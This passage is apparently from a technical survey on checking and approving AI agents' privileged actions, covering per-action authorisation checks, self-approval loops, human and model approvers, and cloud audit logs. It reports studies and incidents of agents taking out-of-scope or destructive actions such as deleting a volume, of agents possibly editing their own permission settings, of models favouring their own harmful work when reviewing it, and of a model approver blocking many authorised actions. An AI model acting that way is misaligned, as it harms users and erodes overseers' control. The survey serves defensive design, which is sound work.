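| Model | Agent received no notice | Agent received a notice | Agent could look up the status |
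|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because they exclude runs that its provider refused to answer. In some runs without a notice, the agent could not discover the change, so not all of these figures reflect poor judgement. The last column is more worrying because most models often failed to look up a status available to them.

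Santos-Grueiro's own system, CommitGate, checks authority as part of the operation that makes the change, leaving no gap between the two. No unauthorised change went through, but the scoring used the same rule as the check, so that result was certain in advance. Two other results are more informative: the check refused no legitimate changes in these tests, and agents could often continue after a refusal. In a separate coding test, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system in 12 runs with the three strongest models. In 11 of them, the agent published to a test system instead, as its instructions allowed.

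A check can allow an unapproved action if it tests whether each fact is current but not whether the facts come from the same decision. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone issues approval 4 for that version and then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active and version 8 is current, so a check that tests the two separately would allow a change to version 8 that no active approval covers. CommitGate requires the approval and the version to come from the same decision.

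When one service holds the approval and another holds the ticket, CommitGate uses a short-lived permit that works only once. If the owner withdraws the approval after the system issues the permit, the permit can still work until it expires.

An approval can also remain valid after the information behind the action has become outdated. Zabolotnii gives the example of an agent that drafts a medication order from an old list of the patient's medicines. Every tool call may be permissible, and a check on the final call would find a valid patient and a valid drug. To catch the outdated list, the check would also need the list's date and a rule requiring the agent to fetch a new one before it continues.

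### Tasks too vague for a rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to "sort out our cloud bill", and the agent proposes to delete three idle servers. A check can establish that the user may delete servers and that these three exist, but not whether the user wanted them deleted, because the request doesn't specify that. A fixed policy would still return an answer, but only about whether the user has the right to delete them. ToolFence would have a model infer a rule from the request, and in this case the model would have to guess.

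The obvious addition is to ask the user. Pandey and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a deliberately vague version of a sharing task, and it asked for clarification instead of calling a tool. That is encouraging, but it was a small test of one model, and nothing outside the model required it to ask. A check could require this by returning "ask" whenever a call would delete something the request does not name.

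Rules can also come from the organisation's written policy instead of the request. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that blocks every tool that changes data until the agent has met the policy's conditions. Results from other tools have to confirm those conditions, and the user has to consent where the policy requires it. For the idle servers, a policy might require a recent backup and 30 days without traffic. These checks would prevent the worst mistakes, although the user may still have wanted to keep the servers.

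A clear task can become vague as the agent works. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the surrounding software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which these summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the limits users had set. If a user began with "don't touch the database", that instruction may be missing from the summary by the time the agent proposes to change the database, and a check that works from the summary would not have it either. The software therefore needs to extract such limits at the start and store them outside the conversation.

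### Rules that misread the task

If the model that writes a rule misreads the request, as ToolFence's might, the check enforces the mistake. For example, if a user asks an agent to archive last year's logs and the model writes a rule that permits deleting them, the check will allow the deletion. Someone or something other than the model has to compare the rule with the request to catch the mistake. Yan, Weng and colleagues found that models leave out necessary permissions and grant unnecessary ones, which suggests that such mistakes would be common.

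Mellafe Zuvic avoids the problem by letting no part of a rule come from a model, even during drafting. The operator then has to anticipate every legitimate value. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses Progent from outside, describes writing rules by hand as "error-prone". It also calls Progent's model-written updates a possible weakness, because their safety depends on how the developer words the model's instructions. It recommends that a separate model evaluate each update. A second model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way as the first.

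Progent's test for wider permissions helps with later changes to the rules, but it compares those changes with the existing rules. If the first rule already permits deleting the logs, the agent can delete them without an update that widens its permissions.

*ActGov* (2026) gives the model the smaller role of only classifying facts, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an email, and applies fixed rules to the results. The model can still misclassify an argument, but it cannot approve a deletion on its own.

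A per-action check may read the user's request correctly and still allow a harmful action. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's permissions on 285 unauthorised calls, and only five got through. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave an attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence correctly confirmed that the number came from the user. To stop the payment, it would have needed an independent record, such as a list of accounts the organisation had already verified.

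### Delay and false refusals

The usual objection to checking every action is that it slows agents down and blocks legitimate work. The developers of three systems measured both effects.

| System | Added time | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| CommitGate | 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds per change | No legitimate changes refused in the 18-task test |
| Hossain and colleagues' monitor | 24 milliseconds per check (median) | 7 of 120 legitimate calls blocked |
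| ToolFence | About 4 seconds per task | Completed tasks down by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points with Qwen3-max |

Checks that follow fixed rules add too little delay to count much against them. At 24 milliseconds each, 100 checks add 2.4 seconds to a task, which is little compared with the time a model takes to choose 100 actions. Checks that call a model are slower. ToolFence calls a model only for some actions, but it still increased the average task time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

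The objection is fair for some designs. Li and colleagues also measured CaMeL, an earlier system in which a model writes a program for the task and a special interpreter tracks the data through it. CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDojo, as ToolFence did, but it took 81.7 seconds per task and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.3% to 43.1%. These figures come from the developers of a rival system, although they tested both systems on the same tasks with the same model.

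The risk of false refusals is harder to dismiss, because some of the reassuring results come from very small samples. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, which is compatible with a true false-refusal rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues have better evidence, with no refusals among 227 legitimate calls, though these came from a limited set of banking and memory tests.

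A low error rate can also add up over a long task. Hossain and colleagues' monitor blocked 7 of 120 legitimate calls, or 5.8%. If a task had ten such calls and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be

1 − (113 ÷ 120)¹⁰ ≈ 45%

Their agents each lost only four of 120 tasks, far fewer than this, but the tasks had at most 15 steps, and few of those steps would have needed a check.

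Many false refusals come from missing information. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record from their monitor, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 77%, because the monitor blocked calls it could not assess. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which general safety rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs did not include approvals or times. Better records would reduce such errors without loosening the rules.

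The tests also contain far more attacks than ordinary work does. In Hossain and colleagues' test of the monitor, half of the calls were violations. Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls and only ten are violations. At the same error rates, the monitor would block about nine of those ten, along with roughly 580 legitimate calls. The organisation could block fewer legitimate calls by checking only actions with serious consequences. It could also send the blocked calls to a person, who would have to find about nine violations among almost 600 calls.

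## Approval, and how an agent can come to approve itself

When a check cannot decide on a request, or blocks too much legitimate work, a person or another system has to decide instead. An approval is their decision that a proposed action may go ahead. An approver considers a particular request, whereas a policy applies one earlier judgement to every request that matches it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls a step of this kind a "prescript". They expected it to discourage abuse by giving a person the opportunity to judge whether access is necessary.

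An approval adds little if the requester controls it. In a self-approval loop, the party that requests an action also controls, directly or indirectly, the decision to allow it. The loop exists even if the party never uses that control.

### Two keys and two people

The case for a second decision rests partly on an older idea, Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege". A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different holders can keep the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples are bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. In a computer system, the holders can be people, organisations or separate programs.

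The other idea is separation of duties, the rule that no single party can carry out every step of a sensitive operation. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in 1987 from business practice, where the main worries are fraud and error. When a company buys something, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. An employee who invents an order cannot get it paid unless colleagues collude.

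Separation of duties allows one person to perform both duties, but not on the same transaction. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as they never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The system then has to record who prepared each voucher. Cloud approvals usually work this way, so an engineer can request access and also approve a colleague's request.

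Both ideas lead to the same design when the parties are people. They lead to different designs when an approver is a program, because a program can hold a key but cannot be an employee with a duty.

### Four ways to lose the second decision

In the simplest case, an agent can approve its own request because it uses an identity that can both request and approve access. Suppose a coding assistant works in the session of an engineer who is allowed to approve access to production systems. If the assistant requests access, the approval system cannot distinguish the engineer's approval from the assistant's.

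A Google Cloud entitlement can let an agent take a role whenever it asks, without approval. An administrator has already made that decision and the agent does not control it, so the agent is not approving itself. However, nobody reviews the individual requests.

A requester may also be unable to approve anything itself but able to change the rule or the list of approvers. Saltzer and Schroeder explain the difficulty with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could read a file, it is not enough to check the file's access list. One also has to check whether O'Hara can change the list, then whether he can change who may change it, and so on. The same reasoning gives a test for approvals:

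A = A₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …

A₀ is everyone who can approve the action, A₁ is everyone who can change A₀ or the rule it applies, A₂ is everyone who can change A₁, and so on. A requester that belongs to any of these sets has at least indirect control over the decision. The list of approvers shows an administrator only A₀. The deployment pipeline that could assign roles across an entire Azure subscription probably belongs to A₁ for many approvals in that subscription, even though it isn't on any list of approvers.

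For an agent on a laptop, the rule is often stored in a settings file. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. At its "approve" level, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders freely, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. The developers added this requirement because an agent that edited its own configuration without asking could change its permissions. At the "autopilot" level, agents act without confirmation, so this protection depends on which level the user chooses.

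The approver may be another agent. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity systems, proposed to NIST that an agent needing more permissions should send its request to a human approver "or to another authorized agent". Whether this amounts to self-approval depends on who controls the other agent. Surapani and colleagues separate the authority behind an action into layers: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its helper agents and the tools. If a main agent creates both a worker and a reviewer and writes the reviewer's instructions, it controls both sides of the decision, so the two agents count as only one source of authority.

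Two agents built on the same model but run by different administrators are not in a loop, because neither controls the other's decision. They may still make the same mistakes, which weakens the second decision. The definition does not cover how serious this weakness is, so it has to be measured by experiment.

Lastly, a person may approve so automatically that the agent's request settles the outcome. Strictly, this does not meet the definition either, since the person can refuse at any time. How far it amounts to the same thing depends on how much the approval changes the odds that an action is acceptable:

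odds of a bad action after approval = odds before × (share of bad actions approved ÷ share of good actions approved)

If an approver accepts 95% of good requests and 5% of bad ones, the fraction in brackets is about 0.05, and approval cuts the odds of a bad action to about a twentieth of what they were. If the approver accepts 95% of both, the fraction is 1 and approval leaves the odds unchanged, so in practice the agent makes the decision even though the person has the authority.

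### What the providers' controls stop

Cloud and code-hosting services offer several safeguards against these arrangements, most of them older than AI agents.

The most direct safeguard bars requesters from approving their own requests. Microsoft Entra does this for role activations. GitHub does it for pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, and can also require approval from someone other than the person who made the latest change. Without that second rule, a reviewer who added code to a colleague's pull request could approve their own work.

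These rules compare identities, so they work well if each agent has its own identity and poorly if it borrows a person's. Even with separate identities, they can miss an engineer approving a change that they told an agent to write, because the change is under the agent's name and the approval is under the engineer's. A stricter rule would also bar whoever gave the agent its task from approving the change.

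Another safeguard limits the permissions that an identity can pass on. On AWS, an administrator can let an agent create roles only if each new role carries a particular permissions boundary. The agent then cannot use a role's own policies to give it permissions outside that boundary. The administrator also has to stop the agent from removing or editing the boundary, or the agent is back in O'Hara's position. The boundary reduces what the agent could gain by approving its own requests, but it does not make anyone else review them.

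Organisations can also keep the policy under separate administration. AWS applies organisation-wide policies from a management account, and administrators of the other accounts cannot change them. These policies do not restrict the management account, so an agent with broad permissions should not run there. AWS's advice to put its access broker in a separate account follows the same principle. Separate administration is the main defence against a requester that changes its own rules, but it fails if the agent finds a credential for the other account.

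Many organisations keep their cloud policies as code in a repository, and a pipeline applies them. Anyone who can change that code can change the rules. A protected branch is a version of the code that accepts changes only under set conditions, such as an approving review. This stops an agent from editing the rules that govern it unnoticed, provided the agent cannot change the live policy directly. On GitHub, repository administrators can bypass branch protection unless someone turns that exemption off.

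| Safeguard | One identity requests and approves | Requester can change the rule | Approver is a related agent | Person approves by habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesters cannot approve their own requests | Stops it | No effect | No effect, as the identities differ | No effect |
| Limit on permissions passed on | No effect | Limits the gain | Limits what a new agent can do | No effect |
| Separate administration of policy | No effect | Stops it if the agent cannot reach the administrator's credentials | Can stop an agent from choosing its own approver | No effect |
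| Protected code branch | Stops authors from approving their own changes | Stops it for rules kept in the code | No effect if a related agent counts as a reviewer | No effect |

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot switch Anthropic's coding agent into either of its two riskier modes, one in which a model approves actions and one that skips approval altogether. An agent can normally edit files in the project it is working on, so it could otherwise use the settings file to loosen its own approval rules. The user can still choose those modes elsewhere.

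These safeguards all control who may approve an action, but none affects how carefully the approver reviews it, so the last column of the table lists no remedies.

### How carefully people approve

NIST warns that relying heavily on human approval carries a severe risk of "consent fatigue". It compares this with attacks that flood a user with sign-in notifications until the user accepts one. An agent that asks too often has a similar effect without an attacker, because users learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. NIST adds that organisations ask for approval partly so that someone is accountable for the action. A reflexive click undermines that too, because the person logged as the approver never really considered the action.

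Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high acceptance rate alone proves little, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful person would also accept.

A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

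The testers therefore approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If people approve about 97% of ordinary commands, the ratio is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or 0.89, so the odds that a command was dangerous were only about 11% lower after approval than before. The figure is rough because the 97% comes from ordinary users, not the testers. The testers also had no stake in the code and worked in a test environment, so engineers guarding their own database may well be more careful. Still, with a reduction this small, approval hardly seems to work as a second decision.

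Users also replace individual approvals with standing ones. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The rule covered every shell command for 5% of users, and another 43% had allowed general-purpose interpreters, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

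The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work, appears less often than a request to run a single command, and probably gives people more to think about. Users may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger, so the figure measures whether they pay attention more than how accurately they judge risk. It supports NIST's interest in approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a course of action once instead of answering a prompt at every step, though someone still has to check that the agent keeps to the plan.

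### Models as approvers

Anthropic's main response was to give most of these decisions to a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews proposed actions in place of the user. It does not review file reads or edits to files inside the project, partly because users can inspect and reverse those edits later.

The classifier's quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Human approvers usually lack this protection. The default rules also tell the classifier to block changes to the agent's own permission settings. This addresses the O'Hara problem, but it relies on a model's judgement rather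 than a fixed barrier.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. This stops an agent from trying variations indefinitely until one gets through.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, and people stopped six that it had allowed. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, but the gap is too large to be explained by small design choices.

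Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Auto mode did less well on real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. Its classifier missed 17% of the 52 cases that Anthropic collected, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

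Consent is also the weak point in a more demanding test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had created the tasks to test auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Many of the requests deliberately leave out a limit. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but the answer key permits deleting only that user's own files.

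The model approvers accepted 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions. The researchers could not show that any product's approver blocked out-of-scope actions more often than authorised ones.

They then resubmitted the recorded actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the missing limits. The fraction in the table is the share of out-of-scope actions approved divided by the share of authorised actions approved, so 1 means that both kinds of action were approved at the same rate and approval does not indicate whether an action was authorised.

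| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Fraction | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 1.15 | 8% | 0.08 |
| Codex | 92% | 1.02 | 20–26% | 0.21–0.27 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 1.13 | 20% | 0.20 |

With the original requests, these approvals were useless. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, however, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke, so a human approver who did not know the user's intentions would also have had to guess. In such cases, the sensible response is to ask the user, but the study did not measure how often that would be necessary.

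Using stronger models as approvers did not solve the problem. A stronger OpenAI model approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual model. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's approver, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer whenever a request reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tests, Opus 5.5 wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

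When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. A clear instruction at the start of a task was more effective than an approver later on. The limits came from the answer key, though, so the test doesn't show how well users or administrators would write them.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's approver rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. It blocked the 46 of these that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action seemed small or reversible. A fixed rule blocking any action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped all 16.

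Other errors came from missing facts. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that approvers who could not see those outputs missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, even with clear limits. The rate fell to 4% when approvers could see the outputs. Anthropic deliberately withholds tool outputs from its classifier because attackers can plant instructions in them. An approver therefore needs information about the target that cannot be distorted by what the agent reads. Looking up the job's owner directly in the cloud service would be safer than giving the approver everything the agent has read.

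### Agents that review one another

An approver's average error rate can be misleading if its errors coincide with the agent's. The chance that a bad action goes ahead is

P(agent proposes it) × P(approver misses it, given that this agent proposed it)

Suppose an agent proposes a bad action in 2% of tasks, and its approver misses 10% of bad actions in a standard test. If the approver misses the same share of this agent's bad actions, it will approve a bad action in 0.2% of tasks. The figure rises to 1% if it misses half of them. This might happen when the agent and approver run on the same model, because the reasoning that made an action look acceptable to the agent also makes it look acceptable to the approver.

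In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models each rate the same action in two settings. The action appeared once in a fresh conversation as something to assess, and once as the model's own earlier work in the same conversation. The models tended to judge it as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own work. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that had followed an attacker's planted instruction. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own.

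The bias was stronger for bad work than for good, which made the two harder to tell apart. For a randomly chosen pair of code changes, one that passed its tests and one that failed, the model gave the passing change the higher score 99% of the time when it rated them in a fresh conversation. This fell to 89% when it rated its work in the same reply that produced it. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

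The bias came from continuing the conversation, since telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code hardly changed its ratings. An organisation can therefore avoid much of this bias by having the approver start afresh. Anthropic's classifier, for example, does not read the agent's messages. The study used older models and short tasks, and it does not rule out other mistakes that two copies of a model would share.

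In the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and approver and missed 80% of out-of-scope actions, while Codex used two different OpenAI models and missed 93%. The agents proposed different actions, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that using a different model as approver helps little if it lacks the rule it needs to apply.

A fresh conversation does not guarantee a useful review either. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible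 to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams of agents made worse choices for patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and five points or less for two less capable models. On a news recommender task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so greater capability did not reliably make teams better or worse.

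The researchers then added an approval step, so a programmer could not finish a piece of work until a reviewer accepted it. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

The main reason seems to have been that nobody felt responsible for the whole system. Teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task and a smaller share in the recommender task. A reviewer can be right to approve one part of a system that still harms patients as a whole.

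The most effective approach was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and their agents made design choices rather than approving cloud permissions. The result still fits the findings on permission checks, where approvers also did much better once someone had written down the limits.

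However, letting the safety agent change any file raises a problem for separation of duties. If it writes a fix and also accepts it, one party has again carried out every step. For a sensitive cloud operation, it would be safer to let the reviewing agent stop a change and send it back, and have another identity make the change.

Approvals can also become unreliable when one agent delegates work to another. In the helper agent's conversation, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. An approver that reads only that conversation will treat the task as authorised, even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it can still be compared with the user's request. It checks the helper's actions again at the end, but then it only attaches a warning to the results.

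### Whether an automated approver is a second party

The two older theories lead to different answers. Separation of privilege requires two conditions, or keys, that no single failure can satisfy together, and Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly allow separate programs to hold them. A model can hold one of the keys if the requester cannot change the model's instructions, choose when it runs or supply all the facts it relies on. Claude Code's classifier only partly meets these requirements. It ignores the agent's explanations, but the agent's tool calls still make up much of its input, and a user can switch to a mode that skips the classifier.

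Separation of duties also requires that the parties be able to refuse each other and answer for their decisions, because its purpose is to stop one person from completing a fraud or concealing a mistake. A model can't be held accountable for its decisions. It carries out the instructions of whoever configures it, so for this purpose its approval counts as that person's or team's. When an engineer's agent makes a request, there are two parties if a security team runs the approver, but only one if the engineer runs both the agent and the approver, however many models take part.

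Requiring human approval can satisfy separation of duties yet make an organisation less safe. The paid human testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands that auto mode mostly stopped. For obvious dangers, the evidence favours the model by a wide margin. The case for a model approver is much weaker when a request depends on what someone meant to permit, because only a person with authority over the system can supply a missing limit. The model approvers in the study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues could apply such a limit quite well but could not invent it.

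The objection also leaves out deliberate misuse. An engineer who wants to delete evidence can tell an agent to do so, and an approver that checks for the user's consent will find it. Anthropic lets organisations list actions that its classifier should never approve, even at a user's request, but this helps only with actions that someone thought to list. For other actions, a second person is still the better safeguard. FedRAMP's controls on separation of duties and dual authorisation, and SOC 2's criterion on segregation of duties, also arose from concerns about what one person could do alone.

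For routine work, an automated approver under separate administration is a reasonable second approver, and often a better one than a tired user. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but the study with paid testers suggests that this will work only if such reviews are rare. An organisation could let the automated approver block obvious dangers first and reserve human review for a few operations, such as deleting a production database or changing who may approve. The human reviewer should see the target's owner and current state, taken from the cloud service, before reading the agent's description.

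## What the log of a privileged action shows

After a request goes through, the main evidence of what happened is the cloud provider's audit log, which records principals' requests. On AWS this log is CloudTrail, which AWS says helps customers answer "Who did what, where, and when?" That question doesn't cover why an agent acted, which is often what an investigator most wants to know.

### The fields in an entry

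CloudTrail records each request as an event, a block of named fields. The fields below matter most for a privileged function, meaning an action that ordinary users may not take, such as deleting infrastructure. AWS describes them in *CloudTrail userIdentity element* and *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| Field | Contents | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| userIdentity | The identity that made the request and the access key that signed it | AWS sometimes leaves the key blank |
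| sessionContext | The role behind a temporary credential and the time AWS issued it | Mostly for temporary credentials |
| sourceIdentity | Who originally took on the role | Present only if an administrator has set it up |
| eventName and requestParameters | The action and its arguments | CloudTrail drops the arguments if they exceed 100 KB |
| responseElements | What the service returned | Empty for requests that only read |
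| errorCode and errorMessage | Why a request failed | Absent if it succeeded |
| eventTime, sourceIPAddress and userAgent | When the request finished, its network address and the client software | The client software describes itself |

CloudTrail also hides some values. In AWS's sample entry for a program that publishes a message, a notice replaces the message's subject and text.

Many actions are logged only if the customer turns on logging for them. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail logs management events by default. These are operations on a resource as a whole, such as deleting a bucket or changing a role's policy. Data events are operations inside a resource, such as deleting a file or a database row, or running a Lambda function. Customers have to turn these on for each type of resource and pay for them. Network activity events, which cover requests sent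 through a private connection to AWS, and Insights events, which flag unusual activity, are also off by default.

AWS does not let anyone delete a bucket until it is empty, so an agent that destroys a bucket of customer records has to delete the files first. By default, CloudTrail records the deletion of the empty bucket but not the more serious deletion of the files.

### One deletion, three entries

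Suppose a bucket called "staging-logs" has been deleted, and an engineer called Alice may have been involved. These simplified log entries show the same deletion made in three ways.

```
1. With Alice's own credentials
   eventName        DeleteBucket
   bucketName       staging-logs
   type             IAMUser
   userName         alice

2. Through a role that several agents share
   eventName        DeleteBucket
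   bucketName       staging-logs
   type             AssumedRole
   role / session   agent-tools / worker

3. By an agent with its own role, acting for Alice
   eventName        DeleteBucket
   bucketName       staging-logs
   type             AssumedRole
   role / session   agent-role-cleanup / task-4821
   sourceIdentity   alice
```

The first entry shows that someone or something with Alice's access key deleted the bucket. It could have been Alice, a coding agent on her laptop or a thief. The network address might point to a thief, but it cannot distinguish Alice from an agent on the same machine. The client software may not help either, because both may use AWS's command-line tool. If Alice says the agent did it, the entry cannot confirm or refute that, which is why NIST objects to people and agents sharing credentials.

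The second entry shows that a program using the agent-tools role deleted the bucket, but not which agent it was or whom it was working for. Ellin (2026) describes this situation in *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, a post on the blog of Teleport, which sells access products. A user asks an agent to list their buckets, and CloudTrail records a name like "agentcore-bot". An investigator can go back one step, to the entry for when AWS issued the temporary key. That entry shows what took on the role, usually the server that runs the agents rather than the person who gave the instruction.

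The third entry narrows the search to one role, one session and one person. AWS advises customers to create a role for each type of agent, so two running copies of the cleanup agent would share a role, and only the session name would distinguish them. The program that starts the session supplies the session name and the source identity, so the entry is only as reliable as that program. An agent that could start its own sessions might be able to give someone else as the source identity. For people who sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS can instead record a user ID in the onBehalfOf field. This is better evidence because the ID comes from the sign-in service.

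Even if the log correctly names Alice, it does not show that she wanted the bucket deleted. She may have asked for a report on storage costs. To find out, the investigator needs her conversation with the agent. Steele's method of adding the agent's session identifier to the log is most useful here, because it lets the investigator trace a missing bucket to the session in which the agent deleted it.

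### Following an action through several services

Suppose the cleanup agent runs a Lambda function that deletes the bucket. The function has its own role, so the log entry for the deletion contains that role and perhaps the function's name, but not Alice's name. The call that started the function is a data event. If the customer has not turned on data event logging for Lambda, no entry connects the agent to the deletion.

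A reader of the log also has to put the entries in order, because CloudTrail does not write events in sequence. Each timestamp shows when a request finished, not when it began. Events can arrive late, with a note explaining the delay, so an entry missing an hour after an incident may still appear. When one action involves two AWS accounts, each account gets its own entry and the two share an identifier. No shared identifier links CloudTrail entries to another company's log. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's volume at Railway, so a search of AWS's logs would not have found the request. An organisation that wants to follow a task across companies needs to put its own identifier, such as a ticket number, in every log.

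Surapani and colleagues propose a fuller description of each tool call, with seven parts: the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope that the user delegated, the time and session, and evidence of where the information behind the call came from. They separate the history of authority, for example from Alice to the cleanup agent to the function, from the history of content, such as a web page whose text ended up in the agent's instructions. CloudTrail's sourceIdentity field holds a single name, so it shows where the chain of authority started but nothing about the content. They argue that a person should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

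AWS's WorkSpaces for AI agents gives an agent a virtual desktop on which it operates ordinary business software. 최 (2026) reports in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* that the service authenticates the agent and the employee separately and puts both identities in the work record. It also captures the screen just before each action and assembles the images into a video, with a summary written by a model. KBY Technologies relays a report that the agent identities AWS previewed in December 2026 will also give each helper agent its own credentials. Readers of the log could then distinguish a main agent from the helpers it creates.

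Other proposals aim to link an agent's actions to a person. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can bind those actions "back to human authorization", and plan a project to demonstrate ways of doing this with existing standards. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system that ties each agent to a verified legal owner. Two public agencies each hold part of the link, and identifying the owner requires a legal order to both. This protects privacy but would slow an urgent investigation.

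### The action, the decision and the stated reason

An agent's deletion of the "staging-logs" bucket could leave three records. CloudTrail may log the action, a gateway or approval system may record the decision to allow it, and the agent's transcript may contain a reason, such as "this bucket is no longer in use".

The records of an authorisation decision, an approval and the action itself can each exist without the others, though people often treat them as one record. A gateway in log-only mode records a denial but lets the action go ahead. An approval can stay on file for an action the agent never took.

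CloudTrail records little about why AWS allowed or refused a request. If AWS refuses a request, the error message may give the cause, such as a network policy that denied it, but some services don't log refusals at all. If AWS allows a request, the entry has no field for the policy that allowed it, so an investigator has to work that out from the policies in force at the time. Customers of CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store for events, can add the conditions that AWS evaluated, but ordinary trails leave these out. According to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, the store closed to new customers on 31 May 2026.

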